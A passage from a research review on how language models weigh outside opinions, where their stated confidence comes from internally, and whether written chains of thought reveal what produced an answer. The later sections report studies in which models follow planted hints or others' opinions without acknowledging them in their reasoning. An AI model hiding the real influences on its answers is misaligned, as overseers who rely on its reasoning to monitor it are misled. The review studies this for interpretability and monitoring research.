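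Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, compared experts, friends and other language models as sources. They gave four models yes-or-no questions about short passages, general knowledge and ethics, 300 of each. The prompt added that one, three, five or nine of these sources had all given the same answer. Each kind of source gave the correct answer half the time, so the experts were no more reliable than the friends.

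| Questions | Wrong answers followed: nine experts | Wrong answers followed: nine language models |
|---|---|---|
| Short passages | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| General knowledge | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Ethics | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Friends had about as much influence as language models. The percentages include questions that a model would have got wrong anyway, especially in ethics, where accuracy without outside opinions was between 62% and 87%, so the gap between experts and language models, which is 20 to 25 points in every row, is better evidence of how much the label matters. It would be unfair to call this gap an error, because experts usually know more than friends and the prompts contained no indication that these experts didn't.

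Bajaj and Tiganj also measured the change in Llama 3.3 70B's log-odds on the questions about passages. When nine experts gave the wrong answer, the log-odds of that answer rose by 7.97, compared with 3.70 for nine language models and 2.31 for nine friends. A Bayesian would shift by the same amounts if the nine sources were independent and each expert was right about 71% of the time, each language model 60% and each friend 56%. These percentages may overstate how much the model trusts each source, because if it discounts its initial leaning, as in Kawada and Kellis's experiments, some of each shift comes from that discount.

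In a second experiment, one person and one language model gave opposite answers. The tested models changed their own answers on only 4% to 13% of questions. When they did, they adopted the answer of a human expert 81% to 95% of the time, depending on the type of question, but that of a friend only 28% to 40% of the time. Models therefore probably give more weight to a forecast that the prompt attributes to "an expert" than to one it attributes to "a friend" or "another AI".

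### The model's own earlier answer

Neither study told the models how accurate a source was. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) did so in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, which let them calculate exactly how much a Bayesian would update. Their main model, Gemma 3 12B, chose between two possible latitudes for a city. It then read the choice of another language model, along with the percentage of such questions that this adviser got right. The adviser was fictitious, so the experimenters could set its accuracy and its answer.

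Gemma's confidence rose about 1.1 times as much as a Bayesian's would when the advice agreed with its choice, and fell about 2.6 times as much when the advice disagreed. Even when an adviser's accuracy was 50%, no better than chance, Gemma usually switched to the adviser's answer unless its initial confidence was above 77%.

A discounted prior can produce this lopsided pattern. Suppose a model is 80% confident and an adviser is right 70% of the time. A Bayesian would go up to 90% after agreement and down to 63% after disagreement. With a prior weight of 0.65 and a tilt of 1.45, the model would go up to 91% and down to 37%, moving 1.1 times as far as the Bayesian after agreement and 2.6 times as far after disagreement. After agreement, the discount lowers the model's confidence while the tilt raises it, so the result is close to the Bayesian answer. After disagreement, both lower it. These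 numbers were chosen to match the pattern, and the experimenters did not fit this formula, but the example shows that a model need not treat criticism as a special kind of evidence to produce the pattern.

Those results are for conversations in which the experimenters had hidden Gemma's original choice. When the advice disagreed with that choice, Gemma changed its answer 85% of the time if the choice was hidden and 39% if it was visible. Seeing the choice also raised Gemma's confidence by about 21 percentage points on average, although its earlier answer contained no new information. To check that Gemma wasn't simply copying the answer it saw, Kumaran and colleagues gave it an easy question about which number was even and replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma then changed the answer about three-quarters of the time, compared with 9% when its real answer was visible.

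This may help explain why Opus went back to its first estimate in one of the 2024 conversations about superintelligence. A user who asks for a number, adds an opinion and asks again is testing the opinion against both the model's leaning and the number it already committed to in the conversation. Starting a new conversation for each version of the prompt removes that commitment.

### Judging an opinion and using it

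Kawada and Kellis tested whether a model gives little weight to an answer that it can recognise as wrong. They used propositional constraint puzzles, in which each variable must be set to true or false. Each constraint is a statement such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the solution must satisfy all of them. It is easy to check a proposed solution by going through the constraints one by one, but finding a solution can be hard.

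In the using task, the models adopted solutions that broke at least one constraint in 93% to 100% of cases. In the checking task, when they could write out their working, eleven of the twelve models rejected at least 90% of such solutions, and Llama-3.1-8B rejected 73%. Rejecting a solution made almost no difference to whether a model adopted it, since each model still adopted 93% to 100% of the solutions it had rejected. Qwen3-32B adopted all of the faulty solutions in the using task despite rejecting all of them in the checking task.

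One reason for caution is that the version of the checking task that allowed working included only faulty solutions, so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. A separate test of individual constraints suggests that indiscriminate rejection was not the main explanation, as eleven models scored between 67% and 100% on a measure where rejecting everything would score 50%. Another reason is that a model that can't find a valid solution may return the proposed one because it has nothing better. Ministral-3B, for example, solved only 2.6% of the puzzles unaided.

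The split was less extreme in physics and molecular biology, where the models could write out their working before answering. In the 18 combinations of model and problem type with informative results, models adopted between 42% and 99% of the wrong answers that they had rejected. But ten of the twelve models wrote a median of 33 tokens or fewer, out of a permitted 4,096. Gemma-4-31B wrote more, and its adoption of wrong answers fell from 45% when it wrote least to 21% when it wrote most. Chat models that reason at length before every answer may therefore do considerably better than these results suggest.

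For contested opinions, a model's assessment of an argument and the argument's effect on the model's estimate are separate things to measure. A model might rate an expert's reasoning as weak when asked about it directly, but still give a much higher probability whenever that expert's forecast is in the prompt.

### Tracing the influence through the network

Kawada and Kellis also traced how a proposed answer gets from the prompt to the reply, mostly in Llama-3.1-8B. They converted activations from the middle layers into token scores to see which answer scored highest at each stage. When the prompt proposed no answer, the model's most common wrong answer scored highest by the output layer on 48% of problems, and the correct answer did on 13%. When the prompt proposed that wrong answer, it scored highest on 98%.

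The proposal worked mainly by strengthening the proposed answer, and this effect was about nine times as large as any weakening of the correct answer. The effect also depended on how the prompt described the number. When the prompt contained the same number in the same position but said it belonged to an unrelated problem, the model gave it as its answer 33% of the time instead of 86%. So the model was not just repeating a number it had recently seen.

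The experimenters used patching to find where in the layers the influence moved from the proposed answer's position in the prompt to the position where the model was about to write its reply. They copied activations from a run with a different proposed number into one position or the other. Patching had more effect at the proposed answer's position in the early layers and at the reply's position in the late layers. The crossover came 79% of the way through the layers in Llama-3.1-8B and 81% in Qwen3-8B. But patching any single layer at the reply's position reversed the outcome for no more than 19% of the problems, so no single layer determines the outcome.

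In another test, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the proposed answer. The probability of its most likely wrong answer then fell back close to what it had been without any proposal, so the model's original leaning was still present despite the message's influence.

The same methods help explain why checking a proposed answer often fails to affect the model's final answer. A model can quickly test a proposed sum or product by checking its last digit. A probe on the activations detected whether a proposal had passed this test, scoring 0.84 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.75 for Gemma-4-E4B, compared with about 0.47 for guessing. Steering along the corresponding direction raised Gemma's acceptance of proposals from 37% to 53% but barely affected Llama's. Llama's answer therefore depended little on the test result, even though the result was at least as easy to read from its activations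 as from Gemma's.

Llama-3.1-8B judged a proposed answer before and after replying to each of 60 problems. Before replying, it labeled the proposal correct on 58 problems. It then adopted the proposal on 28, and afterwards labeled it correct on 29. The experimenters then replaced the activations just before the reply with activations from runs in which the model had not adopted the proposal. With this change, the model never adopted the proposal. Its earlier verdict was still "correct" on 58 problems, but its later verdict was "incorrect" on all 60.

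In the altered runs, the experimenters' intervention changed the model's answer, and the model's later verdict changed to match. The J-lens, a tool for reading the words that a model is disposed to say, does not pick out the part of the activations responsible. This is a small test on one fairly weak model, but it is direct evidence that an answer can cause the verdict that follows it. Such a verdict therefore can't be trusted as a record of what the model thought of an opinion before answering.

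### Forecasts from crowds and markets

In nearly all of these experiments, one answer is right and the prompt either supports it or doesn't. A prompt quoting three experts who put the chance of a catastrophe at 5%, 20% and 60% is different, because whether the 20% forecast counts for or against the catastrophe depends on the model's initial estimate. Kawada and Kellis's formula doesn't specify how to convert a quoted probability into a tilt. If the model treated the forecasts as separate messages, a prior weight of 0.4 would multiply the first expert's tilt by 0.16 and the second's by 0.4, and the third's would count in full. Nobody has shown that models discount earlier forecasts this way when a single prompt lists several.

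Forecasting experiments come closer to the case of contested opinions, because nobody knows the answer when the model gives its probability. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, collected 1,613 pairs, each with a question from the forecasting website Metaculus and a news item from after October 2023. Six small models gave a probability before and after reading the news, and the researchers compared the change with the change in the human crowd's forecast. The models matched the crowd on whether the probability should go up, go down or stay the same only 22% to 35% of the time. When asked for only the direction, the best model matched the crowd 49% of the time. Giving models the whole series of news items instead of the latest one did not help, and often made the results worse.

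Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models respond too little to new information. Part of this result may come from how they measured it. The models answered on a scale from 1 to 10, so they couldn't express a small change, but even a tiny movement by the crowd counted as up or down. A model that sensibly stayed at 6 while the crowd went from 58% to 60% would have been marked wrong.

The result also seems to conflict with Kawada and Kellis's, where models gave up much of their initial leaning after a single message. Both results could hold, because a model can simply repeat a proposed answer but has to work out from a news item which way the probability should move, and how far. Models may well give too much weight to other people's conclusions and too little to evidence they have to interpret themselves.

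A crowd's forecast is a conclusion of this sort, but adding it to the prompt produced no measurable improvement in Yuan and colleagues' experiment. Larger models do respond to such forecasts. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) gave four models, the largest with about 120 billion parameters, 4,974 questions that already had a forecast from a prediction market, a crowd or a statistical model. Each model answered with and without seeing that forecast. Seeing it reduced the average gap between the model's answer and the forecast from 12.6 to 7.2 percentage points.

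If the models moved by the same proportion on every question, they gave the outside forecast an effective weight of about 0.43. Tiwari and colleagues found that the most accurate weighted average of the outside forecast and the models' independent ones gave the outside forecast about twice that weight, 0.87. Seeing the outside forecast made the models more accurate, but their forecasts then added less than half as much to the weighted average as before. They had lost some of their independent information without coming close to the outside forecast's accuracy. Tiwari and colleagues think the figures are consistent with the models imitating the outside forecast, but they don't claim to have proved it.

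Good results from a model that sees the crowd's forecast are hard to interpret, because the model may just be repeating it. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), the market price or crowd estimate was the most powerful single input for questions that had one, and a system that only repeated it scored well. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) had models treat the market's probability as a baseline to evaluate when predicting which words company executives would use in calls with investors. This made the models' forecasts better calibrated, and combining them with the market's probability improved the results further.

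Simple averaging is a high standard for any model that weighs forecasts. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which Schoenegger and colleagues found that a combination of 12 models rivalled a human crowd on 31 questions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that averaging several independent forecasts was far more accurate than relying on one, and that taking the median or dropping the extremes made little difference. But a supervising model that investigated the disagreements between forecasts did substantially better than the average. This is encouraging evidence that a model can weigh forecasts well, although the forecasts all came from the same system rather than from people with opposing views. The improvement in accuracy also doesn't show how much weight the model gave each forecast.

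By contrast, anyone can read off the weights in Tiwari and colleagues' weighted averages. The models' combined weight averaged 0.20 for the markets and crowds with the least participation and 0.03 for those with the most. After calibration, the best single model had 25% more error (the squared difference between the probability and the outcome) than the outside forecasts, but a weighted average of those forecasts and all four models had 3.35% less error than the outside forecasts alone. The researchers could set these weights because they knew how thousands of earlier questions had turned out, and there is no such record for questions about the end of the world.

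## Where inside the model does a stated confidence come from?

Editing the opinions in a prompt shows how much each one changes the answer, but not when the model computes a number or what that number depends on. Researchers have studied this mostly for a model's confidence in its own answers. A model that writes "90% confident" after answering a trivia question might be reporting the token probabilities behind its answer, reporting a separate evaluation of that answer, or just writing the sort of number that usually follows a request for confidence.

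### Asking a model and measuring it

A model that has learned English grammar should give "are" a higher probability than "is" after the words "The keys to the cabinet". Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, measured such probabilities directly. They also asked models which word was most likely to follow the same words, and measured the probabilities of the possible replies. If a model could report its own next-word probabilities perfectly, both methods would give the same result.

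Hu and Levy compared language models' answers to prompts with direct measurements of the probabilities the models assign to words. They tested three Flan-T5 models and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on predicting words, choosing plausible words and judging grammar. The two methods gave different results, and the direct measurements were nearly always the most accurate. The methods also agreed less as the question moved further from predicting the next word. A model's wrong answer to a question about grammar therefore doesn't prove that it lacks the relevant knowledge.

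These models are old, but later work has kept the distinction. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) tested whether a model's answers about language matched its own probabilities better than they matched another model's. A model with some special access to its own probabilities should show this closer match, but the experiments found no compelling evidence of it. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) points out that this conclusion rests on a failure to find an effect, and that other experiments have found models unusually good at learning to predict their own outputs. It treats questioning a model and measuring its probabilities directly as complementary methods, with the first testing something like comprehension and the second testing production.

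Direct measurement has limits too. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) compared sentence probabilities with the scores of a grammaticality probe. In six models, the correlations were only between 0.09 and 0.47, so a model's activations can separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones in a way that its token probabilities don't fully reflect, and the same could be true of confidence.

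### Computed on request or stored in advance

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tests two hypotheses about when a model computes its confidence. Under the "just-in-time" hypothesis, the model computes its confidence only when asked to state it. Under the "cached retrieval" hypothesis, the model evaluates its answer automatically, stores the result in its activations and retrieves it when asked.

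Most of the experiments used trivia questions and Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. The prompt contained a question, Gemma's earlier answer and a line break, followed by a request for Gemma to rate its confidence using one of ten categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without writing out any reasoning. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activations at the line break can't depend on the request that follows. If they already contain the confidence that Gemma goes on to report, the model computed it before it reached the request.

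The researchers first used steering. They took the 25 answers with the highest stated confidence and the 25 with the lowest, all of them correct, and calculated the average difference in activations between the two groups. Adding this difference at the line break raised Gemma's stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered it. The effect peaked around layers 21 to 25. At the final colon of the prompt, where Gemma was about to write its rating, the effect peaked later, around layers 30 to 35. One would expect this order if Gemma formed an estimate at the end of the answer and then retrieved it. Steering had no effect at the token just after the line break or at the last position before the answer began.

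In the patching test, the researchers replaced the answer in the prompt with an uninformative average of other answers, and Gemma's confidence fell to the lowest category. Restoring the original activations at the line break in layer 25 alone recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while doing the same at the next token recovered none. Restoring the activations at the final colon in the late layers recovered nearly all of it, but this result is less informative because the model produces its rating directly from that position.

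The activations at the line break might have represented the content of the answer instead of an evaluation of it. To check, the researchers copied these activations from one question to another. Activations from a low-confidence answer lowered Gemma's confidence when copied to a high-confidence answer, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between two answers with similar confidence had much less effect. Since the questions were unrelated, this is good evidence that the activations contained something specific to confidence.

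The last causal test blocked attention between positions to trace how information about confidence moved through the model. With a short prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, blocking attention from the final position to the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than blocking attention to an irrelevant token. Blocking attention to the line break changed up to 21%. So Gemma didn't seem to compute its confidence from scratch at the final position.

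The results were less clear with the longer prompt. Blocking the direct route from the line break to the final position had no effect, probably because the information could travel through the more than 100 tokens in between. When no later token could read the answer, 70% of the ratings changed, compared with 40% when only the line break could read it. The remaining influence could have come from an estimate stored on the last word of the answer, or from processing after the request. Kumaran and colleagues call cached retrieval the dominant pathway in the settings they studied, but not the only one. Their evidence that an estimate exists before the request is stronger than their evidence that the reported number comes mainly from it.

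The stored signal also contained information beyond the token probabilities. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, such as their average and minimum, together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence. Activations at the line break explained a further 38%. These figures depend on how researchers tune the probe. In another analysis, activations at the line break explained about 75%, compared with about 20% for activations just before the answer.

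Kumaran and colleagues conclude that Gemma evaluates how well an answer fits the question. That would make its stated confidence a richer signal than the average token probability, but the stated confidence was slightly less accurate. A common measure of accuracy is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer receives a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. Gemma's stated confidence scored 0.71, and the average token probability scored 0.75.

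The main results held for a numerical rating scale, for mathematics and general knowledge questions, and for the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B, although one swap effect on the general knowledge questions was not statistically significant. The researchers also tested Magistral Small, which writes out its reasoning before answering. Patching and swapping activations at the line break again affected its confidence, but erasing them did not. The information behind its confidence was spread across the written reasoning, especially near the end, so the model had another way to retrieve it. Current chat models that reason at length may therefore depend less on information stored at any single point.

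### Correctness or commitment

A model's stated confidence is supposed to be the chance that its answer is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this with eight models, four of which wrote out their reasoning. In the first stage, each model answered a question and rated its confidence. In the second, it saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". Nothing in the first stage mentioned this choice.

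Stated confidence predicted the later decision much better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale. Token probabilities did not reliably predict one better than the other. In the four models that answered without reasoning, Kumaran also removed the part of stated confidence that overlapped with the token probabilities. The remainder still predicted the decision (median score 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than guessing (median score 0.49).

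Gemma 4 31B's activations also predicted its later decision better than they predicted whether its answer was correct. A probe just after the answer scored 0.94 for the decision, while another probe at the same position scored 0.66 for correctness. Steering along the part of the confidence direction that didn't overlap with token probabilities changed how often Gemma declined to answer, so the link between the activations and the decision was partly causal.

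Kumaran interprets stated confidence as a readout of the model's readiness to commit to an answer. But an honest, mistaken estimate of correctness would produce much the same pattern. Wrongly believing that Sydney is the capital of Australia will lead someone both to report high confidence and to stand by the answer. Kumaran's analysis can't distinguish a mistake that affects both the rating and the decision from a separate readiness to commit. Kumaran accepts that an estimate can count as confidence without being accurate. On either interpretation, a high confidence rating is better evidence that the model will keep to its answer than that the answer is right.

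*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) also found that stated confidence and token probabilities were partly separate signals. In four models, each improved predictions of when the model would decline to answer, even after accounting for the other.

### Accuracy and inflated confidence inside the model

Models may contain better information about their accuracy than their stated confidence reflects. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) tested three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one probe to predict how often a model answered a question correctly over 50 attempts, and another to predict its stated confidence. In Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe's predictions correlated at 0.80 with the true success rate, even though the prompt hadn't mentioned confidence.

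The two probes relied on almost unrelated directions in the activations. The cosine similarity between these directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, stayed below 0.04. Miao and Ungar infer that the model encodes how likely it is to be right but does not use this when stating its confidence. On mathematics problems, steering along the confidence direction could move Mistral-7B's average stated confidence from 65% up to 99% or down to 23%.

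Two probes can have directions at right angles and still pick up related signals. Suppose one probe reads only the first number in a list of activations and the other reads only the second. If the two numbers always rise and fall together, so will the readings. Miao and Ungar also trained their two probes on activations from different prompts. With a different method of finding the directions, the similarity between the accuracy and confidence directions reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same reply. The relationship between accuracy and confidence inside a model therefore seems to depend on the task in the prompt.

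This helps reconcile the result with the experiments on stored confidence. In their main confidence prompt, Miao and Ungar asked the model how likely it was to answer a question correctly, without having it answer. The signal at Gemma's line break appeared only after Gemma had an answer to evaluate. Someone can expect to do well on geography questions and still doubt a particular answer, so the two kinds of confidence need not use the same activations.

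In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of excessive confidence in two models with 3 billion parameters. They replaced each confidently wrong answer with the right one, which in some cases made the model less confident. They used these cases to find which connections inside the network favoured ratings such as 80 or 90 over ratings such as 10 or 20.

Removing the 3,000 most important of more than 500,000 connections in the network eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high ratings. The most important components were in the middle and late layers and acted at the final position, just before the model wrote its rating. Adjusting ten of these components cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy on one set of questions from 49 percentage points to 11 for Qwen, and from 57 to 2 for Llama. A small gap doesn't necessarily mean that a model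 can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, because a model that gave every answer a confidence equal to its overall success rate would also have a small gap.

Zhao and colleagues' result is compatible with a stored estimate, which a model could form at the end of its answer and then inflate before writing the number. These smaller models may instead rely less on storage and compute more of their confidence at the final position. The experiments concentrated on that position, so they can't show which explanation is right.

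### Is the signal Bayesian?

If a model's confidence came from Bayesian updating, it should depend on the evidence in predictable ways. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, using the difference between the model's scores for two answers. With two options, this difference is the log-odds of the token probabilities, not a confidence the model states in words.

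Four models made simple visual judgments about images, such as which of two patches had the higher contrast. The experimenters varied the strength of the evidence and added irrelevant differences between images that occasionally caused errors. As the evidence gets stronger, an ideal observer should become more confident in its right answers but less confident in its errors, because random variation that outweighs strong evidence usually does so only slightly. The models showed this pattern in every visual task except one, where one model's confidence in its errors stayed flat. Two models also showed it when judging which of two cities had more people, although Qwen was right only 62% of the time.

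The signal also affected behaviour. On the contrast task, the researchers told Qwen to withhold any answer with less than a 60% chance of being right. It withheld 88% of its answers, and 99.95% of those it kept were right. But 91% of the withheld answers were also right, so Qwen withheld far more than the instruction called for. It could rank its answers well but did not convert that ranking into sensible probabilities.

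The pattern doesn't prove that the models calculated Bayesian probabilities, because a signal that measured the strength of the evidence without adjusting for its reliability would pass the same tests. Kumaran and colleagues note that distinguishing the two would require changing strength and reliability separately. The difference matters for weighing opinions because a Bayesian would treat a forecast of 60% differently depending on how reliable the forecaster was.

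In a harder task with blurred images, the score difference still helped predict which answers were right, but the models' confidence in their wrong answers no longer fell as the evidence got stronger. Kumaran and colleagues don't settle whether the models used a cruder rule in this task or relied on evidence that the experimenters hadn't measured.

### Why the findings differ

The experiments differ in their models, in what they measured and in whether the model had already answered.

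| Study | Main models | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Kumaran and colleagues (stored confidence) | Gemma 3 27B | Confidence in an answer already in the prompt |
| Miao and Ungar | Three families, 7–8 billion parameters | Mainly confidence stated without giving an answer |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two models, 3 billion parameters | Excessive confidence in wrong answers |
| Kumaran | Eight models, four with written reasoning | Confidence compared with later decisions |
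| Kumaran and colleagues (Bayesian signals) | Four models that process images | Score difference between two answers |

These differences could explain much of the apparent conflict. For example, the score difference in a visual task could behave in a Bayesian way while the same model's stated confidence is badly inflated. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) warns that different measures of confidence need not reflect a single underlying belief. Across 30 models and 10 tasks, *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that stated and internal confidence matched only weakly on individual questions. The match tended to be better on easier tasks and for stronger base models.

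Studies also disagree about how informative stated confidence is. In Kumaran's experiments on commitment, the models without written reasoning scored only 0.51 to 0.68 at separating right answers from wrong ones. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports 0.96 for a DeepSeek model and 0.94 for Claude Sonnet. That test used just 99 trivia questions, and DeepSeek got only nine wrong, so its score could easily change with different questions. Kumaran's questions were also much harder for the models, which got at least a third of them wrong.

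Even within the small trivia test, DeepSeek's calibration depended on how the researchers measured its confidence. When they asked it afterwards whether its answers were true, the probability it gave to "true" averaged 78%, although 91% of the answers were right. The confidence it stated alongside its answers was much better calibrated.

### Confidence learned from training text

A model must have learned from its training how people express confidence. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, tried to find the training documents responsible. They mainly studied the OLMo models, whose training data are public. For each test question, they retrieved ten documents worded like the question and answer, and ten worded like the request for confidence and the model's reply. They then estimated each document's influence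 by comparing the change that training on it would make to the model with the change that training on the test conversation would make.

Documents about the subject had the greater influence in about 44% of comparisons for OLMo2-13B, 59% for OLMo2-7B and 54% for the older OLMo-7B. Xia and colleagues suggest that the largest model may imitate expressions of certainty without basing them on the subject. But the differences are modest, and the search could miss relevant documents that used different words.

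The results barely changed when Xia and colleagues left the stated confidence out of the calculation, which makes the interpretation less certain. They take this as a sign that the method is robust. It could also mean that the method mostly measures influence on the question, the answer and the request, and has little bearing on why the model wrote one number instead of another.

Imitation and self-evaluation can both shape a stated confidence. A model could learn the phrase "almost certain" from documents unrelated to the question, then use an internal evaluation to decide when to write it. The wording of a model's own reasoning may also affect its confidence. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that, in two reasoning models, phrases such as "perhaps" went with higher confidence, while others, such as "calculate" in one of the models, went with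 lower confidence. This correlation is surprising if confidence depends on how certain the reasoning sounds, but it doesn't establish that the phrases caused the difference.

### From confidence in an answer to the probability of an event

Confidence in an answer is different from the probability of an event. If a model writes that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 30%, its confidence in that answer would be the chance that 30% is a good estimate, by whatever standard one uses. Finding where the model stores this confidence would not reveal where the 30% came from.

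The stored signal in Gemma also came after an answer. Opus had no earlier answer to evaluate when it opened its 2024 replies with "30–40%". The experiments make it more plausible that a model can compute an estimate before a prompt asks for one, but they don't show that Opus did.

It is also unclear whether the mechanism that inflates confidence would inflate a forecast. A high confidence rating for an answer expresses certainty, but a forecast can express certainty with a number near 0% or near 100%. If the mechanism makes high numbers more likely in general, it might raise a model's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe. The models in Kauk's survey mostly gave figures around 10% for existential catastrophe, so any such effect can't be very strong on that question.

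Some research has looked at something closer to the probability of events. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) reports that language models' internal representations reflect human judgments of how plausible events are, but a plausible event can still be unlikely to happen by a given date. Piskorz and colleagues came closer in another respect, with probes that could predict Llama 2's numerical forecasts before the model wrote the first digit. Those forecasts continued a series of numbers, though, and involved no opinions.

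None of the studies above traces how a model forms the probability of an event from several people's opinions, and research that does is hard to find. Researchers could adapt the methods used on Gemma by placing several forecasts in a prompt, followed by a line break and then a request for a probability. If the activations at the line break already predicted the model's final estimate, and swapping them between prompts moved that estimate in the expected direction, the model would probably have combined the forecasts before the request. Changing one forecast at a time would then show how much each contributed to the stored estimate.

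## Does the reasoning written before an answer show how it was reached?

Unlike reasons given after an answer, a chain of thought can influence the answer because it comes first. If a model goes through three experts' forecasts, calls one more reliable and settles on 30%, a reader will naturally assume that those steps produced the number. Researchers have tested this assumption in several ways, and the results depend heavily on how hard the task is for the model.

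### Two routes from prompt to answer

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) describes two routes by which a prompt can affect an answer. In the first, the model puts the relevant information into its written reasoning and draws on that text to answer. In the second, the information goes straight from the prompt to the answer, because the model can still attend to the whole prompt when it writes the answer. Both routes can operate at once.

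Jia and her coauthors set three requirements for faithful reasoning, where *P* is the prompt, *C* is the chain of thought and *A* is the answer. The reasoning is sufficient if it leaves little uncertainty about the answer, meaning the entropy *H*(*A* | *C*) is low. It is complete if someone who has read it can predict the answer almost as well without the prompt as with it, meaning the conditional mutual information *I*(*P*; *A* | *C*) is close to zero. It is necessary if changing it would change the answer.

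Suppose a model reads forecasts of 5%, 20% and 60%. It writes that the middle expert seems the most reliable but the most worried one deserves some weight, so the answer should be about 30%. This reasoning is sufficient because a reader can predict the answer from it. It is incomplete if raising the lowest forecast would raise the answer without changing the text. It is unnecessary if the model would still answer 30% with the text deleted. A reader who sees only one reply can check whether the reasoning is sufficient, but not whether it is complete or necessary.

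To test whether they could measure these properties, Jia and colleagues compared two models on science questions where an added hint had changed the model's answer. Four other language models judged that Qwen3-8B had acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. Qwen also ranked as more faithful on a measure of sufficiency and on measures of how sensitive the answer was to small changes in the prompt or the reasoning. But DeepSeek ranked as more faithful on one measure of necessity, which compared each model's answers with and without access to its reasoning.

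Jia and colleagues conclude that this last measure is unreliable. Instead, Qwen's reasoning may have been more explicit about the hint while its answers depended less on that reasoning. The measures that gave the expected ranking are only weakly confirmed, because even a useless measure would rank two models correctly half the time.

### Planted hints

A common way to test whether written reasoning shows how a model reached its answer is to plant a hint in the prompt and check whether the reasoning mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues rearranged the options in multiple-choice prompts so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong, which lowered their accuracy by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the models never mentioned the pattern in their reasoning. The essay *the case for CoT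 unfaithfulness is overstated* takes this to refute the simplest view, that everything influencing the answer passes through the written text, but how much of the influence does pass through it remains an open question.

Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a broader version, which Young (2026) summarises in *Lie to Me*. They added six kinds of hint to questions from MMLU, a test of 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that didn't acknowledge the hint were longer than the ones that did, so a long explanation isn't necessarily complete.

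Young repeated the test on twelve models whose parameters anyone can download, with 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. Some hints, called "sycophancy" hints, suggested an answer as somebody's opinion. When such a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it only 53.9% of the time.

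That figure is less reliable than it looks. Young had three automatic classifiers label the same 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the answer, and the overall rates of acknowledgment they found differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For the sycophancy hints, one pair of classifiers agreed barely more often than chance. It is apparently hard to decide whether a model that writes "the professor may be right about A" has acknowledged the hint's influence or only mentioned the professor.

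Models trained to reason at length do better on this test. Chua and Evans (2025) found this in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, and Barez and colleagues give the study's figures as 59% for DeepSeek-R1 and 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacks that training. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, the reasoning model QwQ 32B scored 81.7% when the hint came from a "Stanford professor", against 43.9% for the larger but more conventional Qwen 2.5 72B.

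Whether a model acknowledges a hint can also depend on the kind of hint. Young describes a study by Cornish and Rogers, using 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If this holds more widely, a model might write objections to a forecast it treats as unreliable but not mention a useful one that it followed.

The test is also becoming harder to run. *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work* quotes Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4 used such hints much less often than earlier models, and in some settings hardly at all. When a model ignores the hint, the test can't show whether it would have admitted to following it.

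### What a missing hint proves

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) disputes the usual interpretation of these results. A model performs many operations in parallel, and any short text must omit most of them. Reasoning that doesn't mention the hint may therefore be incomplete without being false.

Zaman and Srivastava tested three small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The planted-hint test classed at least 80% of the relevant cases as unfaithful. They then replaced the reasoning in those cases with three dots. For the professor hint, this changed Llama-3.2-3B's answer about 20% to 40% of the time, so the model's reasoning sometimes affected its answer even when that reasoning omitted the hint. The other two models usually changed their answers less than 20% of the time.

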